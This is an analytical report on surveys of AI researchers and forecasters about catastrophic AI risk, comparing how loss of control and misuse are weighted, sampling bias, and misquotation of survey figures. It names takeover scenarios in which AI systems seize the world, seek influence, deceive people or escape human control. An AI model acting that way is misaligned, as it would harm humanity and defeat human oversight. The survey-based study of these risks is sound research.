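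Even if researchers answer perfectly, there are two ways to average the share of risk they attribute to loss of control, and the results can differ. Suppose one researcher puts the total risk at 2% and attributes 90% of it to loss of control, while another puts the total at 40% and attributes 30% of it to loss of control. The average of their shares is 60%, which describes how researchers think an AI catastrophe would happen if one did. Their average total risk is 21%, of which 6.9 percentage points, or 33% of the total, come from loss of control. This second share describes where the group's combined risk comes from, and it depends mostly on the more worried researcher.

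### A division by AI safety specialists

The closest thing to such a survey dates from August 2020. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent it to 135 researchers at organisations that work on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. They then supposed that one had happened and estimated how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause:

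- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to take over the world.
- Many AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, cause extinction or a permanent loss of all human influence over the future.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
- Humans fight a war that would not have led to catastrophe without advances in AI.
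- Someone deliberately misuses AI, other than in such a war.

A sixth option covered all other scenarios. The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for the sixth. The means were all between 15% and 25%, so the means for war and misuse add up to at least 30%.

The first three scenarios are all forms of loss of control. Their medians add up to between 30% and 37.5%, but when the survey team added up each person's own three answers, the median of those totals was 50%. That figure can't be worked out from the separate medians, so a survey has to ask the same person about every cause.

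However, the 50% may be largely due to people's tendency to split percentages evenly among the options listed. An even split among six scenarios would give each about 17%, which is close to all six means, and would give the three loss-of-control scenarios 50% in total. A list with one loss-of-control scenario and three kinds of misuse might have produced a very different result. Individual answers were far from even, since 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one person. But even a slight tendency towards an even split in each answer can shift the average.

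Respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (picking answers at random) to 6 (complete certainty). They thought about AI risk for a living and were told to skip any scenario they had considered for less than an hour. Since even they were this unsure, most machine learning researchers probably have no firm opinion about how the risk divides among causes.

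The survey also defined an existential catastrophe more broadly than the ESPAI defined its outcome, including futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* gives median estimates of the total risk of about 10% at any time and 5% within fifty years. The median rose to 25% if the communities most concerned with long-term risks did no further work on AI safety.

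### A narrower risk with a higher number

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. They worked at places such as OpenAI, DeepMind and the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 44 of them answered. Both questions asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", but each named a different cause:

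| Cause | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity does not do enough technical AI safety research | 20% | About 30% |
| AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | About 40% |

These two causes overlap, and neither contains the other, so their probabilities can't be added to get a total. Bensinger explained in the survey that someone might give the first a lower probability than the second if they thought AI systems could still go wrong after a huge research effort. One respondent gave the first 20% and the second 90%, commenting that technical research was necessary but far from sufficient. Others gave the first a higher probability, and one of them reasoned that a massive research effort might also prevent failures of coordination between people, which have nothing to do with AI systems disobeying anyone.

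The second question is close to the ESPAI's control question, and it excludes successful misuse. For example, it excludes a case where a dictator deploys an AI system to hold on to power and the system works as intended. One respondent answered 56% but said the answer would be 38% if the question were read literally, because the people deploying AI may have bad intentions, and a system that ignored them could then make the future better.

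Bensinger did not ask for the total risk, but Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had asked a similar group about it nine months earlier. The median answer in their survey was 10% for existential catastrophe from AI by any route, including misuse, compared with 30% for one route alone in Bensinger's. As in the ESPAI, people gave a higher estimate for the narrower question, and Bensinger remarked that this was striking.

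Differences between the respondents could explain this result, an explanation that the ESPAI's random assignment rules out. The two surveys went to different people, and five of the 27 respondents who told Bensinger where they worked were from MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the earlier survey. The MIRI respondents' median was 70%. Without them and those who gave no affiliation, the mean for Bensinger's second question falls to 28%, still above the earlier survey's mean of 23% for the total.

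The format may explain some of the remaining difference. Bensinger let people write any number, while the earlier survey gave them a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have suggested that low answers were normal. The reversal between the two surveys is therefore poor evidence that naming loss of control raises people's estimates. It does suggest that subtracting one survey's figure from another's is unreliable, even when both surveys questioned much the same community.

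### Misalignment and misuse in a study from 2025

The newest study to rate misalignment and misuse separately is much larger. Between September and November 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Most of these experts work on AI risk and governance, so they resemble the specialists of the 2020 survey more than the conference authors surveyed in the ESPAI.

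For each risk, experts divided 100% probability among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that current practices would continue and once assuming that companies and governments would take practical, cost-effective precautions. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the risks most relevant here.

| Risk | Current practices continue | With precautions |
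|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Misalignment" here means AI systems that act against human goals or values, possibly by deceiving people or seeking power. Saeri and colleagues report that precautions lowered the probability of misalignment by eight percentage points to 9%, which implies about 17% without them.

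The experts gave misalignment a slightly lower probability than weapons and cyberattacks, the category for deliberate misuse, but the difference is too small to rank the two. The 17% estimate for misalignment falls within the 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) and within the interval for power centralisation.

The two numbers may also come from different people, because experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about. Of the 272 experts, 125 claimed expertise in misalignment and 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, so the two groups could have had no members in common. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in, which could raise every figure in the table.

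These percentages can't be parts of one total either, because experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and those 18 alone would add up to at least 180%. One catastrophe can fall into several categories, and several catastrophes can happen within five years. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it was that at least one would happen.

The category with the highest figure, "dangerous capabilities", covers skills such as deception, designing weapons and hacking. It includes harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and malfunctions, so its figure doesn't separate these causes. The category also overlaps with weapons and cyberattacks, since an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong in both.

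This study also counted events far smaller than extinction as catastrophes. More than a million deaths (about one in 8,000 people alive today), financial losses of over $100 billion or "authoritarian lock-in" would each qualify. AI could do that much damage through hacking without threatening humanity's survival. As with the ESPAI's concern ratings, the short time limit probably also favours misuse over other causes.

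In one question in the study, all the experts could choose from all 24 risks the three that concerned them most for the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation, with 23.5%. Misalignment was not in the top five, so at most 21.6% chose it. This comparison comes from a single group of people, but it measures concern, and an expert's three choices don't show how far apart the risks are.

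### Human takeover and AI takeover

Specialists have also been paying more attention to the danger that people will use AI to seize power. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in the field of existential risk told its organisers which risks deserved more or fewer resources. On a scale from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more", the average was +0.78 for takeovers by humans using AI and −0.14 for takeovers by misaligned AI. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more effort put into preventing human takeovers.

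They didn't necessarily consider human takeovers more likely, since someone can believe that misaligned AI is the greater danger but already gets a fair share of the money. Those who expected AI to be able to do nearly all jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misalignment, and those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. Several widely read papers at the summit had also argued for giving human takeovers more attention, and at least some attendees had seen them before answering.

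The same people gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. That question didn't name any cause, so it can't be compared directly with the ESPAI's general question. Nobody divided the 25% among causes.

### How much of the total risk comes from AI

Forecasting tournaments have gone further in asking the same person to estimate both a total risk and one part of it, but the total is the risk of catastrophe from any source, and the part is the risk from AI.

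The experiment on lightning odds that Karger and colleagues reported came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament brought together 169 people between June and October 2022, including experts on particular risks and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. The median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left, so a world in which AI systems ruled over billions of humans would not have counted, though it would in the ESPAI.

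Participants also estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The superforecasters' medians for this century were 2.13% for AI, 4% for nuclear weapons, 1.8% for diseases and 9.05% for all causes together. The tournament's estimates for AI do not separate disasters caused by misuse from those caused by loss of control.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked similar questions of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer new questions every few months. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers answers from May and June 2026, the most recent in this comparison. Panel members considered a slow future, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental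 and physical tasks.

The median expert put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% in the slow future and 10% in the rapid one. The institute also asked for the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause, and calculated the share of that risk each expert attributed to AI. The median share was about 30% in the slow future and 67% in the rapid one.

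The ESPAI data do not allow this calculation. In the panel, a person's share for AI can exceed 100% only if their answers contradict each other, and an analyst can identify anyone whose answers do. The same method would work for loss of control as a share of the total for AI.

The panel's written comments show how hard it would be to define the causes separately. Some members who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every kind of disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others regarded causes such as nuclear war as substantial dangers in their own right. The two groups disagreed about how to classify a disaster as well as how likely it was. A question that separated misuse from loss of control would have the same problem.

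The Forecasting Research Institute did ask panel members how AI might cause harm, but only for much smaller events, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050. Panel members most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and next from military systems. Transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation of AI ranked lower. These categories mostly describe where the harm occurs, so they don't correspond to misuse and loss of control. For example, cyberattacks are usually deliberate but are in a separate category from deliberate weaponisation.

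People still disagree enormously about the total risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger discussed their differences. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The first figure is more than 150 times the second, so an average of the two groups' estimates for each cause would reflect the worried group's opinions almost entirely.

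### What researchers worry about most

Two surveys polled working AI researchers rather than forecasters or specialists in AI risk. The 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey asked researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, about controversies in their field. On one item, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

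"Decisions made by AI" excludes a catastrophe caused by a person who uses AI to design a virus, so the item is closer to loss of control than to AI risk in general. But agreeing with it means only that a researcher finds such a catastrophe plausible. A researcher who puts the chance at 1% might agree, while one who puts it at 5% might think that too low to call plausible. The survey also had no matching item on misuse, so we can't tell from the 36% which danger researchers took more seriously.

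In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed 4,260 people who had recently posted AI papers online (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). The survey included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three.

| Category | Share of answers |
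|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Loss of control falls under existential risk as well as alignment and control, since the example answer for existential risk is "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction". Some answers may have been in both categories, so between 4.0% and 7.4% of answers mentioned at least one. A larger share mentioned malicious use.

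The figure for misuse is harder to interpret. The example answer for the milder category of incorrect use mentions a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which could equally describe a crime. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, found that few respondents gave any details of the misuse they had in mind. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes "misuse" as a catch-all that hides who would do what. The 10.6% for malicious use could therefore include anything from online fraud to engineered plagues.

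O'Donovan and colleagues regard the 3% for existential risk as a corrective to the attention that media and policymakers give the subject. They also criticise the ESPAI for asking researchers to put a probability on extinction, which they think reveals little about the range of researchers' concerns and doesn't let respondents frame the risks differently. An open question does let respondents do this, but it doesn't measure the probability they assign to extinction, so its results don't contradict a median estimate of 5%.

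We can't infer the median or mean estimate of extinction risk from the share of researchers who name extinction as their biggest worry. Suppose every researcher sees a 5% chance of extinction from AI and a 95% chance that criminals will use AI to do serious harm. They could all reasonably name crime rather than extinction as their biggest worry, even though the median and mean estimates of extinction risk would both be 5%. Suppose instead that 3.4% of researchers see a 50% chance of extinction and name it as their biggest worry, while everyone else sees no chance of it. The median would then be 0% and the mean 1.7%.

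Answers to the open question also depend on what comes to mind. Someone typing a few words will probably think of something from the news or from their own research, and the UCL results show how rarely researchers bring up the danger themselves. The ESPAI asks about extinction by name, so its results show what researchers answer when they have to consider it.

The low figure is still evidence about how researchers treat their own probabilities. Extinction would be worse than almost anything else on the list, so if half of all researchers really believed it had a 5% chance of happening, it would be surprising for so few to put it first. Some may think it is too far off to worry about now. But many who write 5% may mean only that the danger is small and deserves some attention.

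Among researchers who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable, 5% were most worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Loss of control is hard to imagine without very capable AI, whereas malicious use is possible with the AI of 2024. Some of the difference between the two in the table may therefore come from doubts about how capable AI will become.

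### Why the results differ

The surveys differ in who answered, what they asked and how serious the harm had to be.

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Loss of control or misalignment | Misuse and other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2020 | 75 AI safety and governance researchers | Likely cause, supposing an existential catastrophe from AI | 50% (median for three scenarios) | War and misuse, 10–12.5% each; other, 20% (medians) |
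| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 people working on long-term AI risk | Chance that each of two causes drastically reduces the future's value | 30% (median) | Not asked |
| NLP Community Metasurvey, 2022 | Language-processing researchers | Whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe | 36% agreed | Not asked |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters and experts | Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | No division: 0.38% and 3% in total | No division |
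| UCL survey, 2024 | 3,718 AI researchers | Biggest worry, in their own words | 4.0–7.4% of answers | Malicious use, 10.6% of answers |
| Delphi study, 2025 | 272 experts, mostly on AI risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, for each risk | About 17% (mean) | Weapons and cyberattacks, 21%; power centralisation, 18% (means) |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2026 | AI experts | Chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 | No division: 2% or 10% in total | No division |

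Only three of these surveys have figures for both loss of control and misuse. Loss of control was well ahead in 2020, while misuse was ahead in 2024 and slightly ahead in 2025. Some experts may have changed their minds, though these figures alone don't establish that. In 2020, 69% of respondents already said they had become less worried about a single AI system taking over the world since entering the field.

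A simpler explanation is that the surveys asked about harms of different severity. The 2020 survey asked only about existential catastrophes, the 2025 study set a threshold of a million deaths or comparable damage, and the UCL survey set no threshold. Misuse ranks higher as the threshold falls, which makes sense if people expect misuse to cause frequent but limited harm, and loss of control to be rarer but more likely to cause permanent harm. The same person could consistently have given all three sets of answers.

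The newer surveys are a better guide to what experts worry about today, but a study that counts a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe can't replace an older one that asked about humanity's future. For extinction specifically, the best available breakdown of causes is still the one from 2020. It comes from 75 specialists who had little confidence in their answers, and an even split among the six options would have produced the same 50% for loss of control.

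The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could improve on this with little effort, since its members already estimate the chance of a catastrophe from AI. The institute could also ask them to divide that estimate among AI systems that nobody can stop, people who deliberately use AI to do harm, wars and accidents in which humans still control the AI, and everything else. To measure the tendency to split estimates evenly among the options, it could give half of the panel a version that lists terrorists and governments as separate kinds of misuse. If that half gave misuse a much larger total share, the choice of categories would be affecting the answers.

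## Who answered, and how good their forecasts have been

Of the researchers AI Impacts invited, 17% responded in 2022 and 15% in 2023. If those who didn't respond were less worried about AI than those who did, the answers to both extinction questions overstate the worry in the field. There is also reason to doubt the respondents' judgement, because some of their predictions about when AI would be able to do particular tasks looked badly wrong by December 2026.

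### The suspicion that unconcerned researchers stayed away

Grace (2024) presented the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, on an online forum, where a commenter called lilly objected to the low response rate. The commenter argued that many AI researchers are not very concerned about the risks and may not have opened the survey for that reason. Several medical journals ask for response rates of at least 60%, and nobody can rule out this bias at a rate of 15%.

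Recipients had some clues to the survey's subject, because the invitation named some of the organisers and their affiliations and linked to earlier surveys, which had attracted a lot of public attention. Scientific American reported that AI Impacts had received money from funders who promote effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she rarely answers strangers who e-mail her asking for more work. She suspected that the people who did reply were more junior, or keener to make their voices heard. Some critics did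 take part, including Tim van Erven, who later regretted it.

Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences. A higher response rate would not solve that problem, because AI Impacts surveyed only people who had published at the venues it chose.

### AI Impacts' reply

AI Impacts answers that most people had little opportunity to decide whether to take part based on their opinions. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team announced the survey in advance, sent at least four reminders and paid $50 for about 15 minutes' work, which gave people with no interest in AI risk a reason to reply. When lilly suggested inviting fewer people and paying them $100 each, Grace replied that AI Impacts had tried that amount and "if anything it lowered the response rate".

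The response rate is ordinary for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues, who criticise the ESPAI's framing, report 7.6% for their own unpaid survey, a figure that matches the number of people who started it. They analysed answers from 4,260 of the 99,516 people they invited, which gives the 4% that AI Impacts quotes. A survey with an ordinary response rate can still have a biased sample, so these comparisons don't show what the researchers who didn't respond think.

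AI Impacts also doubts that its name attracted worried people. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and one with no logo. Each drew replies from 8% or 9% of recipients before the later reminders. She warns that this was not a careful experiment. However, hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts in 2016, when the median for an extremely bad outcome was already 5%.

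### People who started and then left

Very few respondents left the 2023 survey on reaching the questions about extinction, which suggests that those questions did not put people off. Of the 2,778 people who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey but answered nothing. They could see three pages before having to answer a question, and the third mentions human extinction. If all 492 thought the danger negligible and would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, including them would lower the share of people who gave 5% or more from 58% to about 49%, and the median would fall just below 5%. This assumption is extreme, and AI Impacts thinks many of them left before the third page, but the calculation shows how close the median is to a lower round number.

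The 2022 survey is more vulnerable to bias from dropouts, because only 73% of respondents finished it. Of the 738 people who started, 559 answered the overall-impact question and 536 reached the end, so most dropouts left before giving a probability of disaster. Some may have left when they saw the word "extinction", and others may have tired of the earlier questions.

These losses might explain part of the apparent fall in worry between the two surveys. The share of people giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome dropped from 48% to 38%. If everyone missing from that question in 2022 would have answered below 10%, the true share that year would have been about 36%, and so would not have fallen. The mean answer to the general question was almost the same in both years, which doesn't support this explanation, but so few people answered it in 2022 that a real difference of three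 or four points could have gone unnoticed.

### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Some groups were clearly less likely to take part.

| Group | Participation | Opinions of those who did respond |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Same extinction median as academics |
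| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad |
| Authors with over 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average | Almost the same as everyone else |
| Researchers in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average | Higher extinction median among those educated there |

Correcting for these differences would probably change little. Only about one researcher in ten was a woman, and more answers from Asia would tend to raise the estimates. But the comparison covers only traits that anyone can look up, which don't include worry about AI. Among academics of the same age, sex and country, those more worried about extinction may be more likely to reply.

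AI Impacts' best evidence on whether people's opinions affected who answered comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. These respondents are unlikely to have taken part because they were already very concerned, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. People who took part out of strong concern therefore can't be the reason the overall median is as high as 5%.

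The argument is weaker for the mean. About 10% of respondents said they had given the subject "a great deal" of thought. If they had put the risk at 50% on average, removing them would lower the mean for the general question from 16.2% to about 12%, even if the median stayed the same. Among people who had barely thought about the subject, those with a vague unease about AI may also have been more willing to spend fifteen minutes answering questions about its future.

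The 71% in the article's appendix would make prior thought look much more important, but it conflicts with the same group's median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome. It was probably swapped with the 41% for extremely good outcomes. The 41% can't be right either, because the group's median for an extremely good outcome was 15%, which means at least half the group gave more than 10%. The January 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues has the same numbers, so peer reviewers apparently missed the mistake. The 71% is therefore not good evidence that worried enthusiasts filled the sample, or that thinking about AI makes researchers afraid of it.

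### How large the bias could be

In the forum discussion, Paul Christiano asked how strong the selection would have to be to matter. Let *s* be the share of respondents who gave a high answer, and suppose that people with such views were *r* times as likely to respond as everyone else. The share in the whole field is then

*s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)).

Christiano started from the 40% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. If researchers with that view were three times as likely as others to respond, the true share would be only about 20%. Even a factor of two would have surprised him, because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. He expected a factor closer to 1.5, about what was found for the largest demographic differences in response rates.

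The table applies his method to the people who answered 10% or more in 2023.

| How much likelier worried people were to respond | General question | Control question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 47% | 51% | 4.4 points |
| 1.5 times | 37% | 41% | 4.2 points |
| 2 times | 31% | 35% | 3.9 points |
| 3 times | 23% | 26% | 3.2 points |

Even with the strongest selection effect in the table, more than a fifth of researchers would give extinction or severe disempowerment at least a 10% chance. Selection therefore can't easily explain the finding that many researchers take the danger seriously. The exact median is more sensitive to selection. On the overall-impact question, 58% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. If they were 1.4 times as likely to respond as other researchers, fewer than half of all researchers would hold that view, and the median would be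 below 5%.

A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues adds to this doubt. They put a similar five-outcome question to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 of the 2,652 invited (20%) took part. The median probability given for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. AI Impacts points out that Zhang and colleagues changed the definition of HLMI, among other things, so their median may be lower than in the AI Impacts surveys because of the wording and not because of a better sample.

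AI Impacts accepts that it could do more, for example by paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether their answers differ. The small trial of October 2023 allows a limited version of this test, because it offered payment to only half of the people invited. If the unpaid respondents gave higher estimates than the paid ones, that would suggest that worried people are more willing to answer without payment. But at ordinary response rates, each group would contain only 100 or 200 people, which is enough to detect only a large difference.

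### What the bias means for the gap between the two questions

A biased sample raises or lowers the answers to every version of the question, but it would not by itself create a gap between versions, because the team assigned them to participants at random. Christiano wrote more generally that non-response distorts comparisons between questions less than it distorts the level of any one answer.

The exception is when the wording affects some kinds of people more than others. Suppose that naming loss of control raises worried researchers' answers by 11 points on average and lowers unworried researchers' answers by 2 points, because the unworried researchers set aside some of the risk for other causes. If worried researchers make up 40% of respondents, the average gap is 0.4 × 11 − 0.6 × 2 = 3.2 points, the same as in 2023. But if they make up only 20% of the field, the gap among all researchers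 would be 0.2 × 11 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.6 points.

In that case the wording would still have affected the respondents, but applying the 3.2 points to the whole field would exaggerate the effect. The public data allow a rough check, by measuring the gap separately among those who had thought a lot about the subject and those who had thought a little. If the versions were divided within those groups as in the full sample, the difference between the two gaps would have a standard error of about 3 points, so only a very uneven effect would show up clearly.

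### The mathematics forecasts and the results of 2026

In 2023 AI Impacts also asked when AI would be able to do 39 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Respondents expected mathematics to take the longest. Their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of proving theorems fit for top journals within 22 years (about 2045), and of solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years (about 2050).

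Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included ChatGPT's release, the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. But among people asked to name a date, the typical forecast for when AI would prove publishable mathematical theorems changed by less than a tenth of a year, with a margin of error of about seven years either way.

AI helped solve a Millennium Prize problem three years after the 2023 survey. On November 20, 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*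 (November 2026).

The proof does not meet the survey's exact condition that AI be given a list of problems and solve one "without more input from humans". Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The condition matters because choosing a promising approach can be a large part of solving a problem. But the 2050 forecast would be about right only if AI took more than twenty further years to solve such a problem without human guidance.

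Other results make such a long delay unlikely. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. In November a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a longstanding problem in quantum computing theory, on the third day of a run (The Quantum Insider, *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, November 2026).

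The milestone for publishable theorems instead required AI to prove such theorems "routinely and autonomously" and also to come up with them itself. OpenAI supplied the problems, so its results don't show whether AI can come up with the theorems. They are strong evidence on the proving part, which respondents had also expected to take decades.

### How badly the forecasts missed

If the chance of success were the same every year, a forecast of an even chance within 27 years would imply about an 8% chance by November 2026, and a forecast of an even chance within 22 years would imply about 9%. One early success therefore would not prove such forecasts unreasonable. AI coming close to both milestones is stronger evidence against the forecasts, though weaker than if the milestones were independent, because the same advances in AI contribute to both.

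The forecasts for these tasks may have missed by more than the announced results suggest, because the survey counted a task as feasible once a leading lab could do it within a year if it chose to. That may have been true before anyone announced a result. Joshua Blake, another commenter on the forum, noted that under this definition events can show that a forecast was too late but never that it was too early. If a lab hasn't done a task by the forecast date, it may not have tried.

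For the same reason, it would be unfair to judge respondents only by the successes that came early. Of the 39 tasks, 33 had forecasts of ten years or less, and most of those dates have not yet passed.

### What errors about capabilities imply for risk

AI has advanced faster than respondents expected. Whether their estimates of extinction were therefore too low, and by how much, depends on what they were uncertain about. A person's estimate of extinction from HLMI is the chance that HLMI will ever exist, multiplied by the chance that it causes extinction if it does. If a researcher puts the first at 80% and the second at 6%, the risk is 4.8%, and learning that HLMI is certain to arrive would raise it only to 6%. People answering the overall-impact question are already told to suppose that HLMI will exist, so this correction would not change their answers.

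Faster progress matters more if it leaves less time to prepare. One researcher might see a 3% chance of extinction if HLMI arrives after 2050, because people will have had decades to learn how to control it, and a 12% chance if it arrives before 2030. Another might think that nobody can solve the problem of control until advanced systems exist to experiment on, and would then see little reason to change the estimate with the date. The surveys did not ask how respondents' extinction estimates depended on the date.

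Success in mathematics is also an imperfect sign of progress in dangerous abilities. A computer can check a proof, so an AI system can try many approaches and keep the one that works. An AI system trying to seize power or escape human control would face people who resist, and a failed attempt might alert them. The 2026 results show that respondents underestimated AI in a field with reliable feedback, but they are weaker evidence about how AI will perform where feedback is poor.

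The errors make the extinction estimates less credible, but they do not show whether those estimates are too high or too low. Researchers misjudged what their own technology would do in mathematics, and they have much less experience to draw on when forecasting human extinction. Grace and colleagues had already warned that respondents disagreed so widely on many questions that most of them could not be close to the truth. They added that averaging many poor guesses can still produce a good estimate. That works when people err in different directions, but the combined forecast for mathematics was decades too late.

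Respondents' answers suggest that they did not closely connect the speed of AI progress with its danger. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved much earlier, but estimates of the chance of extinction hardly changed. Different people answered each year, so the surveys can't show whether individuals changed their minds. Even so, it would be risky to assume that AI's progress in mathematics in 2026 would raise researchers' estimates of extinction in a new AI Impacts survey.

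## How the loss-of-control figure was quoted in public

In the spring of 2023, campaigners simplified the 10% median for loss of control into the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. The claim spread so widely that Mathias Sundin (2023), in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, warned that it was becoming a "factoid", something people believe although it is wrong. By that May, AI Impacts had listed ten notable citations of the 2022 survey, five of them in the New York Times.

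### From a median to half of all researchers

One of those five quotations was exact. Ezra Klein's 2023 column, *Ezra Klein on AI*, printed the full question about loss of control and gave the median answer of 10%.

The simpler claim became famous mostly through a talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology. They gave it on March 9, 2023, at a private gathering of technologists and decision-makers in San Francisco, according to the center's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In the transcript from The Singju Post, Harris tells the audience that half of AI researchers put the risk of human extinction "from our inability to control AI" at 10% or more. He then asks whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who made it gave it a 10% chance of going down with everyone on it.

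A median of 10% can legitimately be restated as "half gave at least 10%", but the 2022 answers only just support this. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (not Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face) checked the claim in 2023 and found that 81 of 162 people, exactly half, had answered 10% or more. With an even number of answers, the median is normally the midpoint of the middle two. Here the lower of the two would be below 10%, so the median should also have been slightly below 10%, unless the higher one was above 10%. One more answer of 10% would have made the median 10%, as published, so either the count is one short or AI Impacts used a different convention.

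Later in March, Harris and Raskin presented the survey in two other ways. WilliamKiely (2023), in *AI 'race to recklessness' could have dire consequences*, transcribed an NBC Nightly News interview in which the presenter, Lester Holt, introduced the survey as one of Raskin's points. Holt said that nearly half of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". This figure comes from the question about AI's overall impact, on which 48% gave such an answer.

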